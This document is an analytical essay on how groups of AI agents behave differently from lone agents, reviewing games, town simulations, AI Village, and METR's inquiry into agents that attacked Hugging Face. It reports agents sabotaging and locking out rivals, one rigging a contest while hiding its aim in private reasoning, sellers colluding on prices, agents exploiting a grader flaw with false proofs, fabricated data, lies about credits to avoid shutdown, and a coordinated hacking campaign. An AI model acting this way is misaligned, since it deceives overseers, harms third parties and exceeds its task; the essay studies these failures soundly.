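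Many of the games are social dilemmas, in which each actor gains by a choice that leaves all worse off if everyone makes it. Suppose four shops each have an agent that decides every month whether to put $1,000 into joint advertising. Each $1,000 brings in $2,000 of extra profit, which all four shops share equally. A shop therefore gets $500 from every contribution, whether or not it made one. This is what one shop ends the month with:

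| Other shops that pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This shop pays | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| This shop keeps its money | $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

A shop always ends up $500 better off by keeping its money. But all four shops end up with $2,000 each if they all pay, compared with $1,000 each if they all keep it. Researchers often report the result as welfare efficiency, which is 0% for the worst possible combined total and 100% for the best. In this game, it equals the share of shops that pay.

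Suppose an evaluator tests two kinds of agent only in the first month, when both always pay. After that, tolerant agents keep paying as long as at least one other shop paid the month before, while strict agents keep paying only if all three others did. If three tolerant agents are grouped with a shop that never pays, each still sees two others paying, so efficiency stays at 75%. If the three agents are strict, they all stop in the second month and never start again, so efficiency over 20 months is about 4%.

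The first-month test can't distinguish between these groups. But the evaluator could have found each agent's rule by telling it what the other shops had supposedly done, then calculated the group's conduct from those rules. A failed prediction may therefore mean only that the solo test was too simple.

### Strategies that people can read before agents use them

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used three games in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. The first is the shops' game, which economists call a public goods game. In the second, the collective risk game, the players avoid a disaster only if at least half of them contribute. In the third, the common pool game, they harvest a resource that regrows, but one round of intensive harvesting by everyone can destroy it permanently.

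The researchers had a model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into program code, instead of asking it for a decision in every round. Developers can read the strategy before they deploy it. The code takes almost no compute to run, so groups could have up to 256 players. Users tend to give their agents only a general direction, so the prompts asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy, with four synonyms for each. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in all. Games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

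Willis and colleagues examined each strategy on its own in all 5,461 situations that three opponents could create over seven rounds. They then drew strategies at random to make groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with different mixtures of collective and selfish members, and played each mixture 200 times.

In the public goods game, the selfish strategies behaved similarly when tested individually: Gemini's cooperated in 14% of situations, GPT's in 9% and Claude's in 8%. But Gemini's all-selfish groups kept a good level of welfare, while GPT's selfish majorities fell almost to the worst possible result. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the others in every round except the last, when they were slightly more likely to keep their money. The averages obscured this difference because three quarters of the 5,461 situations belong to the last round. An evaluator could have guessed which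 groups would do better by looking at the individual results round by round.

Group size also affected performance. In the common pool game, Gemini's groups of four did well whatever their mix of strategies, but with 64 players, even groups using only its collective strategies reached just 50% efficiency. Collective strategies could also lead to too much cooperation. In the collective risk game, payments beyond the required half achieve nothing, and the models did best when only about half the group had collective strategies.

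A further simulation let 512 users switch to whatever worked for others. Each user compared results with a randomly chosen peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better the peer did on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of copying is thus 50% when results are equal and 73% at most. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the populations looked like this:

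| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

A group of four sometimes contains only collective agents by chance, and such groups can do so well that other users copy them. Nearly every group of 64 includes selfish agents that profit from the others. Testing a single model could not reveal this difference, because the outcome depends on what users copy.

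The models were small and cheap, and their prompts specified which attitude to take. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and the simulated users had no switching costs or brand loyalty. The results also depend on how strongly users favour success, although larger groups remain riskier. Willis and colleagues treat the findings as signs of risk rather than precise predictions, which seems right.

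The researchers studied groups of fixed programs. Apart from chance, such a group does exactly what its members' code implies, but the researchers still had to run the groups to find out how they would behave.

### Different stories with the same payoffs

If payoffs decided how agents behave, a game theorist could work out the result without testing the agents. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether they do. It contains 1,535 scenarios built from a catalogue of AI risks, each with the structure of one of six simple two-player games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by not limiting its weapons, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if neither limits them than if both do.

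The researchers gave each model the two sides' stories separately, then combined its two answers into an outcome. The fifteen models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of scenarios. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas they reached it 47% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

Individual models differed widely from those averages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98% on the Prisoner's Dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%, with the same payoffs. More capable models did not consistently do better. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models settled on mutual defection in 91% of games on average. So payoffs alone predict conduct quite well in games without a story, but badly in realistic ones.

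The wording of a prompt also affected how well two copies coordinated. In one of the games, both players have to pick the same option without talking. They succeeded 85% of the time when the prompt included the payoffs, but shuffling the order of the options lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points. Some of the apparent coordination came from a habit of picking the first option listed. Agents whose owners write their own prompts can't rely on this habit, because their prompts may list the options in different orders.

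Cobben and colleagues also tried adding institutions, though only by describing them in the prompt. Telling both players that a trusted mediator had advised them raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to 93%. Contracts and messages helped less, and they did harm in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and the worst outcome occurs when neither does. Contracts raised the share of these worst outcomes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%, because a model that expected the other to give way often did not give way itself.

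The two players never interact, so their individual answers always determine the pair's result. The benchmark is therefore a large test of how individual models treat an imagined partner. It provides little evidence about what happens when real partners react to each other. Even without interaction, pairs of different models score 6 points lower than pairs of copies of the same model.

### A preference that no agent has at the start

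Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agents that react to each other, usually in populations of 24. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a short list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions, but its prompt never mentioned that it belonged to a population.

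All four models produced populations that agreed on a single letter, in most cases within 15 rounds. Agents running on Llama 3.1 began without a preference between Q and M, picking M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is close enough to half to be chance. By the third interaction they picked M 56.3% of the time. The preference grew from then on because agents kept meeting others who had already succeeded with M.

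The preference came from how agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. When M and Q were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that analysing isolated agents doesn't easily reveal the group's bias. That is true when an agent's memory is empty. But the 85% and the 45% both describe how a single agent behaves, and an evaluator could measure them by giving one agent invented histories. This looks like the same problem as with the strict and tolerant shopkeepers, where a one-move test misses the rule that matters.

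They also planted agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn a settled convention, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. The 2% figure was one agent in a population of 48. A planner who assumed that all models have the same tipping point would be badly wrong.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged in this simulation. They point out that its code narrows an agent's options to the last word that worked, which makes agreement more likely. They also asked 14 models about the set-up. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice is best, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents may therefore have been repeating published research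 from their training data.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models treated the game as having a single opponent. If pairs had stuck rigidly to their first success, they would have settled on different letters, and the population would never have agreed. Knowledge of the game also cannot explain why a stubborn minority succeeds or why one letter wins more often.

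The critics have a good case about agreement, the least surprising finding, but a weaker one about the bias. The dispute matters less to a forecaster than to a sociologist, because deployed agents will have been trained on the same research. For example, if selling agents agree on a price because they learned in training that sellers often do, buyers will still pay that price.

### When many agents make the same choice

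Anthropic's August 2026 experiments show how similarly copies of a model can behave. In an early version of the game-building trial, 30 agents started at the same time and 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Fiction-writing agents with no guidance on subject kept giving their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program, although they could have discussed who would do what.

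An evaluator could have predicted the branch names by starting one agent 30 times and counting how often it chose the same name. An ordinary solo test wouldn't include that count, because choosing an obvious name causes harm only when agents need different names, as these 18 did. Repeated answers like these are also a source of the correlated errors that can overwhelm an office of a thousand agents.

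Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a job queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the queue accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking often is a sensible way for one agent to get served quickly, so it would probably have passed a test of one agent alone.

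Anthropic also put three to eight sellers in a market. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Elementary economics predicts that identical sellers who meet once will undercut each other until the price reaches cost. If they meet repeatedly, almost any price between cost and the monopoly price is possible in theory, so their incentives alone don't determine what they will charge. Equal prices don't prove collusion, since sellers who compete fiercely also end up charging the same. How far the price stays above the wholesale cost when the sellers can't talk would be more informative, but Anthropic doesn't report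 it. Its evidence of collusion is much stronger for the sellers with a private channel, because they wrote their agreement down.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based another experiment on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model shared a machine, and each was instructed to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them had information about the others. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

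Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's work, locked each other out and disguised what they were doing. Some conflicts ended when one agent shut the others out by force, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce that every agent accepted, while others never ended.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. With 120 runs per model, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. But Mythos agents often shut the others out first and restored their access later. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, favoured measures that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to look as if it was doing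 so.

A lone agent with the same orders would have just rewritten the program, so its owner would have learned nothing about how the agent behaves in a dispute. An evaluator could stage a dispute with a scripted rival, but would have to decide in advance how the rival reacts. A script that always retaliates would make a truce impossible, and one that apologises immediately would make a truce too easy.

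### How cheating spread among 100 agents

Google DeepMind found a group effect while studying how agents collaborate. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises the finding in *Import AI 472* (2026). One hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat. They had a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library of every proof the automatic grader accepted.

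In the first 57 minutes the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader. Its false proofs went into the library, where others studied and copied them, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34. Clark gives these shares:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
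| Objectors | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed |

A discovery that is rare for one agent can easily become common in a group. Suppose a lone agent has a 1% chance of finding such a flaw. The chance that at least one of 100 agents finds one is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the library then makes it available to everyone, because it spreads false results just as well as the honest ones that help the group.

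The 14% cheating rate also understates how willing the agents were to cheat, because most never knew they could. Of the 38 that did know, 14 cheated, or 37%. An evaluator could estimate that rate by showing single agents a library full of false proofs. But those 38 weren't a random sample, and those that turned to cheating were reacting to what happened in the group. They saw others go unpunished and concluded that the rule wouldn't be enforced. They were also losing the race to submit proofs, since each problem closed permanently once any agent submitted one, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

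The objectors did everything they could but failed. They could not remove a false proof or punish anyone, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over. The Next Web reports that the behaviour also appeared in other runs. However, the exact shares come from one run in which every agent affected the rest, so they could easily differ in another. They might change even more if objectors could have a suspicious proof suspended until someone had checked it.

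### Organisations that behave worse than the model they run on

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of members and group in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 jobs to one agent and to an organisation of agents that all ran on the same model. Ten were consultancy jobs based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against a company. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits, which a real lender had achieved by discriminating against borrowers. The other two were software jobs, one of them for a news site where false articles attracted the most readers.

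In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and produced a proposal. The lone agent got a list of the same roles and was told to imagine their discussion. A grading model then scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, which Shen and colleagues define as how closely the proposal follows the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

Organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better at business than lone agents but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Lone agents refused more jobs, which earned them top marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers left refusals out. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from organisations found a gap in the same direction.

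Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, so the agents that estimated revenue or searched the web no longer saw the whole plan. Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored them and later stopped emailing them, so the objections never reached the final proposal. In the software team, reviewers tended to approve whatever passed the existing tests.

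The researchers repeated the work with Opus 4.5, a later model. This table gives the organisation's ethics score minus the lone agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Job | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Treating sepsis on a budget | −0.154 | −0.007 |

On the consultancy jobs, the two models scored about the same alone, with no significant difference, but their organisations differed by about 0.5, which is half the scale. A planner who compared only lone agents would have missed the newer model's main advantage. On the news job, Opus 4.5 was better alone, and its lead was just as wide in a team.

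This shows that organisations of agents can behave worse than single agents, even with realistic jobs and no attacker, but it doesn't show how often they do. Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly didn't, and GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or not. All these models are now old.

### Whether incentives and shared prompts explain all this

A sceptic can give a simpler account of most of these experiments. Sellers who want profit will collude if they can. Agents with contradictory orders will fight, and some will cheat in a contest that rewards whoever submits first. Copies of one model with one prompt will pick the same name, just as a calculator gives the same answer twice. On this account, the experimenters built the results into the set-up, and a planner should study incentives and prompts, which are easier to examine than groups.

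The account explains the branch names well and the job queue fairly well. It does much worse in cases where conduct differed under the same incentives. Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast faced identical dilemmas and did nearly opposite things. Mythos 5 made peace under the same orders that kept older models fighting. DeepMind's agents shared a model, a rule and a scoring system, but some of those that knew about the flaw used it, while a larger number refused. Shen's organisations had the same business goal as the lone agent they were compared with, but behaved differently.

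A better version of the objection is that models do differ, but testing each one thoroughly on its own would reveal how. The Q and M experiment supports this, since the bias was visible in one agent's responses to invented histories. Willis's strategies also support it, since the round-by-round record suggested the right conclusion.

There can be too many possible histories to test them all. With two letters and a memory of five interactions, an agent can face 1,024 different full memories, which an evaluator could test in an afternoon. With ten letters, there are ten billion. Willis and colleagues could check all 5,461 situations for a group of four, but the same check for a group of 64 would cover about 70 billion. Almost none of these would arise in practice. Running the group is a quick way to find the ones that do, and it may be the only way when agents can write whatever they like to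 each other.

### A forecasting contest between solo and group tests

The forecasting trial proposed earlier for single-agent scores would also work for conduct, with four teams of forecasters instead of two. The organiser would run a recent model in settings such as the advertising game, the price market, the shared machine and the consultancy. The teams would predict results such as the average price or the share of conflicts that end in a truce, and would differ only in what they may use:

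| Team | Information allowed |
|---|---|
| Incentives | The rules, prompts and payoffs, but no tests of the model |
| Averages | How often one agent cooperates, lies or breaks a rule when alone |
| Responses | Solo tests with scripted partners and histories, combined in a simulation |
| Groups | Results from smaller groups, or from groups of an older model |

With 120 runs in each setting, the standard error of a share near 50% is a little under 5 percentage points, so the contest could tell good forecasts from poor ones but not rank two good ones. The organiser should also change one rule without warning the agents, for example by closing the sellers' private channel, and ask the teams to forecast the effect. Planners need this kind of forecast most because they usually choose between rules.

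If the incentives team did as well as the others, the sceptic would be right and most tests of conduct, including solo ones, would be unnecessary. If the responses team matched the groups team, evaluators could replace most group runs with better solo tests. A match seems likely in the advertising game, where all an agent learns about the others is how many paid. It seems much less likely on the shared machine, where each agent can do almost anything to the others and then explain itself in writing.

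## What long unscripted trials and real incidents add to controlled tests

The organiser of a forecasting contest has to choose the settings in advance, so the contest can't reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Researchers use open-ended trials to find such behaviour. They give agents real tools, a loose goal and memory that lasts between sessions, then watch them for weeks. Nobody scripts who talks to whom, and there is usually no correct answer to score. The trial produces a very long log, and the researchers decide afterwards what in it matters. Investigators of real incidents work with similar logs, which don't come from a planned trial.

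A log can show that something is possible (an existence proof) without showing how often it happens. If an event occurs in a trial that was run only once, the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 2.5% to 100%. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because researchers choose which events to report after seeing them.

### The AI Village

The agents in the AI Village have their own computers, a group chat, internet access and email. According to Kozobarich, after 40 actions an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Its next session starts from that summary.

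The Village opened in April 2025 with four agents that worked two hours every weekday. By the end of the year, 11 agents were working four hours a day, according to Tekofsky. Kozobarich later counted 27 working eight hours a day, a rise from 8 agent-hours a day to 216. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) puts the cost at about $50,000 a year.

Between April and December 2025 the staff set 16 goals for 19 models. At first, outsiders could join the chat, and with their help the agents raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. The staff closed the chat to outsiders partway through the next goal, a contest between merchandise shops that made $200 in sales. After that, working almost alone, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, though it had no control group. One agent's newsletter gained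 98 subscribers in a week.

In the early period, when the agents were organising the event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts that the other agents accepted as real. It often made up plausible data when it couldn't find real data, then lost track of having invented it. Every agent lost eight hours, which was four days of work for the whole group because the agents ran for two hours a day at the time.

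A claim about a charity grew in a similar way. The agents had built a web page that helps people check which benefits they are eligible for, and they offered it to nonprofits. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, replied with a polite, probably automated refusal. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the page was useful and wrote this into memory as something to mention in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the page to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

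Kozobarich partly blames the memory system for such errors, because a summary tends to keep a conclusion and drop the doubts about it. A lone agent with the same memory system could presumably inflate a claim too. The Heifer episode is therefore weaker evidence of a group effect than the contact list, which caused harm because other agents believed it.

Agents also talked each other out of a true belief. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but some of the others couldn't find the message. By the end of the day the group doubted its own records, and the agent that had first noticed the admission had apologised. Human correction didn't always help either. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had made up, and when people told them it didn't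 exist, the agents took this as an attempt to mislead them.

False claims like these led the staff to look for deliberate deception. They reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent wrote that it would make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a false web address. That is about one summary in 1,700, but it doesn't measure how often the agents lie, because many of the summaries presumably come from moments when an agent had nothing to lie about. The count also leaves out falsehoods that agents told without first writing that they would. Tekofsky reports some of these. For example, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships or users.

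The Village's main limitation is still that it runs only one instance of each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded its own misclicks as software faults, which led it to expect more faults, and for two weeks it believed it was trapped. A fresh copy might have behaved differently. The Village also can't separate the effect of the group from that of its members, although the staff have rerun a few goals with a single agent.

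The staff also removed o3 after it had given false information for months, and told the agents not to send people unsolicited messages. Some of the improvement during 2025 therefore reflects which agents the staff kept and what they prohibited. Later agents often wrote that they were probably in a test, which may have affected their behavior.

Tekofsky writes that the staff could have foreseen all these failures in general terms, but not how severe each would be or what form it would take. That seems right, though it is a more modest claim than that open-ended trials reveal what designers didn't think to test, as they are supposed to. An evaluator who suspected that agents believe each other too easily could have tested for it, but would have had little reason to expect a four-day search for people who didn't exist.

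### Five simulated towns with the same rules

Researchers can avoid relying on a single history by starting several worlds from the same point. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days each, and the towns differed only in the models behind their agents. Each town had ten agents with roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, and live weather and news from New York. Agents needed energy to stay alive. They could vote on proposals at the town hall, where 70% approval was enough to change the rules, share out resources or remove an agent. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception.

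| Town | Agents alive at the end | Violence, theft and arson | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate, with some dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all lost within four days | Rapid and severe | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | None |
| All four models | 3 | 237 offences, mostly early | More votes than any other town, but little agreement |

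The GPT-5-mini agents must have run out of energy, because they never voted and so couldn't have voted each other out. An evaluator who counted only offences would have ranked their town close to the best.

Agents in the Claude town were also less honest than its clean record suggests. Akkil and colleagues found 18 cases, more than in any other town, in which an agent told others it had run out of credits and needed some to avoid shutting down, although the town's accounts showed it still had credits. A language model first flagged possible deception, and the researchers then checked each flag against the accounts and other records. In the mixed town, they confirmed only 12 of 28 flags. Seven were wrong, including some raised against agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire, and nine could not be checked.

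Akkil and colleagues' boldest conclusion from the mixed town is that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it. Their best evidence is that Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. They attribute the difference to the example set by better-behaved neighbours. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the all-Grok town lasted just four days, so the two rates come from very different circumstances. The Grok agents in the mixed town may simply have had fewer violent neighbours to retaliate against.

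Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of its 237 offences, while the third committed three. All three agents shared a model and a town, so their roles, their memories or chance must have mattered a great deal. The conclusion about Claude is even weaker, because Claude agents committed no offences in their own town and three in the mixed one, out of more than 8,000 actions, and a single agent committed those three offences.

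Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report one representative run of each. They say the general pattern was the same every time, though the exact figures varied. Several runs are better evidence than one, but how much better depends on the number of runs. For example, if an outcome has an 80% chance of occurring in any one run, it has about a 51% chance of occurring in all of three runs (0.8³).

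They also suggest that observers could predict a town's fate from its first week. That would be useful to planners, but the researchers noticed the early signs after they knew the outcomes, and one of the towns had already died out by day four. A fair test would be to record a forecast early in a new run. All the authors work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and gains if people see short tests as inadequate. The models were cheap versions that weren't their makers' best even at the time. The team did publish its prompts and logs, so others can check the results.

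### Notes that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a harsher world, built by researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin. Agents move around a grid looking for food, see only what is nearby, and die when they run out of energy or reach a fixed age. They can create offspring, which inherit their personality traits with small changes. They can also leave written notes, which the paper calls artifacts. A note can remain after its author dies, and any agent that finds it can read, change or destroy it.

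The agents used notes to mark food, plan energy sharing and claim authority. In one run, an agent left a note ordering every agent to report to a certain square or face "decisive action". Agents responded with notes declaring independence, and an agent later threatened to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. In another case, an agent posted a false warning so it could collect nearby food without competition.

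Like the Village, TerraLingua produces far more text than people can read, so the researchers had a language model, called the AI Anthropologist, go through the logs afterwards and label what agents, groups and notes did. This model doesn't affect the world it describes, but it could easily make the same kind of mistake as the model that flagged honest agents in Emergence World, and it might find politics wherever agents use political words. Language models learn from many human manifestos, so it is not very surprising that agents use such words.

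The researchers can reset TerraLingua and change one thing, which nobody can do with the Village. Kozobarich describes a version in which the researchers encouraged the agents to be more creative. The agents wrote more notes but spent less effort on finding food and getting around, and their society became less stable. If the same thing happens over enough runs, the researchers can conclude that the encouragement caused it, because they changed the instruction themselves.

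The paper also attributes differences between runs to particular inventions and forms of organisation. This is weaker evidence, because runs that differ in one note soon differ in many other ways. A stronger test would restart the world many times from just before an important note appeared and delete the note in half of the restarts.

Cognizant has a commercial interest in these findings. Its *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) presents TerraLingua as a place where organisations can study networks of agents before deploying them. The team has released its code and data, so outsiders could run the restart test.

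### How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. Some began exchanging messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn from such an event. For the investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

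The investigators first agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part, in what order things happened, and whether the agents collaborated. OpenAI then gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records everything one agent did and its written reasoning, and often runs to many millions of tokens. By matching messages to transcripts, the investigators could usually tell which agent had written a message and what that agent was trying to do.

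The choice of transcripts affects what investigators can conclude. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Using these to estimate the share of agents that took part would have given far too high a figure. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. To check that few were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

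Nobody could read all this in six days. The investigators used pattern-matching programs to sort messages by type, such as questions, results and requests to coordinate. They also had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents sometimes made mistakes that went unnoticed for a while, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have.

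The human investigators misread things too. PHASEONE, a word that appeared all over the board, was part of an agent's name, but until their third visit the investigators thought it was a stage of some project.

### What the agents did together

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Whether that is a high rate of participation depends on which agents one counts:

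| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All that OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| Those that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Those established on the board when the attack took off | 533 | Over 90% |

The top row is relevant to a company that wants to know how likely any one agent is to end up in such an attack, and the bottom row to a planner who wants to know what agents do once their peers have begun. But the agents influenced each other, so even the 90% figure describes only one group on one occasion. The agents were also atypical, because many had an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat.

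Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent showed that the attack could work. According to METR, the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One that had an unusually large budget sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents recruited others, and many specialised in one part of the attack. They also developed rules, such as announcing a risky step and waiting for a veto, but these worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to its plan and went ahead when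 none did.

METR believes the group reached several milestones that even very long-running lone agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. The best argument for this is that some agents risked ruining their own task by running experiments whose results only the other agents could use, and a lone agent would have nobody to pass the results to.

The claim still needs caution because, according to METR, it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were without more experiments. The agents also never found the general cheating method they were looking for during the period METR studied, and some of the coordination may have distracted them more than it helped.

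### What the transcripts reveal about causes

Because the transcripts include the agents' reasoning, they sometimes show how an idea spread. On 9 July one agent set up a mailbox, a separate place on the board for messages to it, but nobody ever used the mailbox. About five hours later another agent created one because the board had become too cluttered, and METR thinks this agent had the idea independently. Later still, an agent looked at an existing mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention, and made its own. Timing alone could not have shown which of these last two agents copied the idea.

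It is much harder to say what would have prevented the attack. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the way the task requires, and METR thinks this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Repeating the launch with only solvable tasks would test this explanation, but about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so METR couldn't run experiments on it. Deactivating the model was a sensible precaution, but it leaves the explanation untested. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

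OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published text. METR took no payment and says that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those METR describes. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers should probably trust the account of what happened more than its tone.

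### Who was posting on MoltBook

Observed behaviour shows what agents can do by themselves only if no person was behind it. This became a problem on MoltBook, the social network for agents, soon after it opened in January 2026. People around the world shared posts about machine consciousness, the end of humanity and a religion based on crustaceans as signs that the agents had developed a culture of their own.

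In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 20 and 3 hours give well over 1.

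Li labelled accounts as autonomous if they scored below 0.5 and as human-influenced if they scored above 1. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts over two weeks were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

Both cut-offs are open to doubt. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability q each time. Its coefficient of variation is √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that posts less often would count as ambiguous even if no human ever intervened, so 15.3% is probably too low.

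Interruptions can also make a regular agent look irregular. MoltBook shut down for 44 hours in the middle of the study. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except during that shutdown would score about 1.4 over 21 gaps between posts, unless the analyst left out the long one.

Li uses that shutdown as the main check on the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, so accounts run by people should have returned first, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular. But Li also reports that the share of regular accounts jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart and attributes this to scheduled agents coming back before people did, which contradicts the first explanation. Neither the wording of the posts nor the details of the owners' accounts matched the timing labels, so they don't help decide between the two explanations.

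None of the six viral themes started with a clearly autonomous account, but Li could classify the timing of the first account for only four of them. If such themes started at random among the accounts, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of those four started in the autonomous group. It is more persuasive that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after the shutdown, and that the platform's own instructions had suggested one of the themes, in which agents write about "my human". Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove the viral stories. The evidence is too weak to support "overwhelmingly", but it is strong enough that the stories can't be used as proof of what agents do unprompted.

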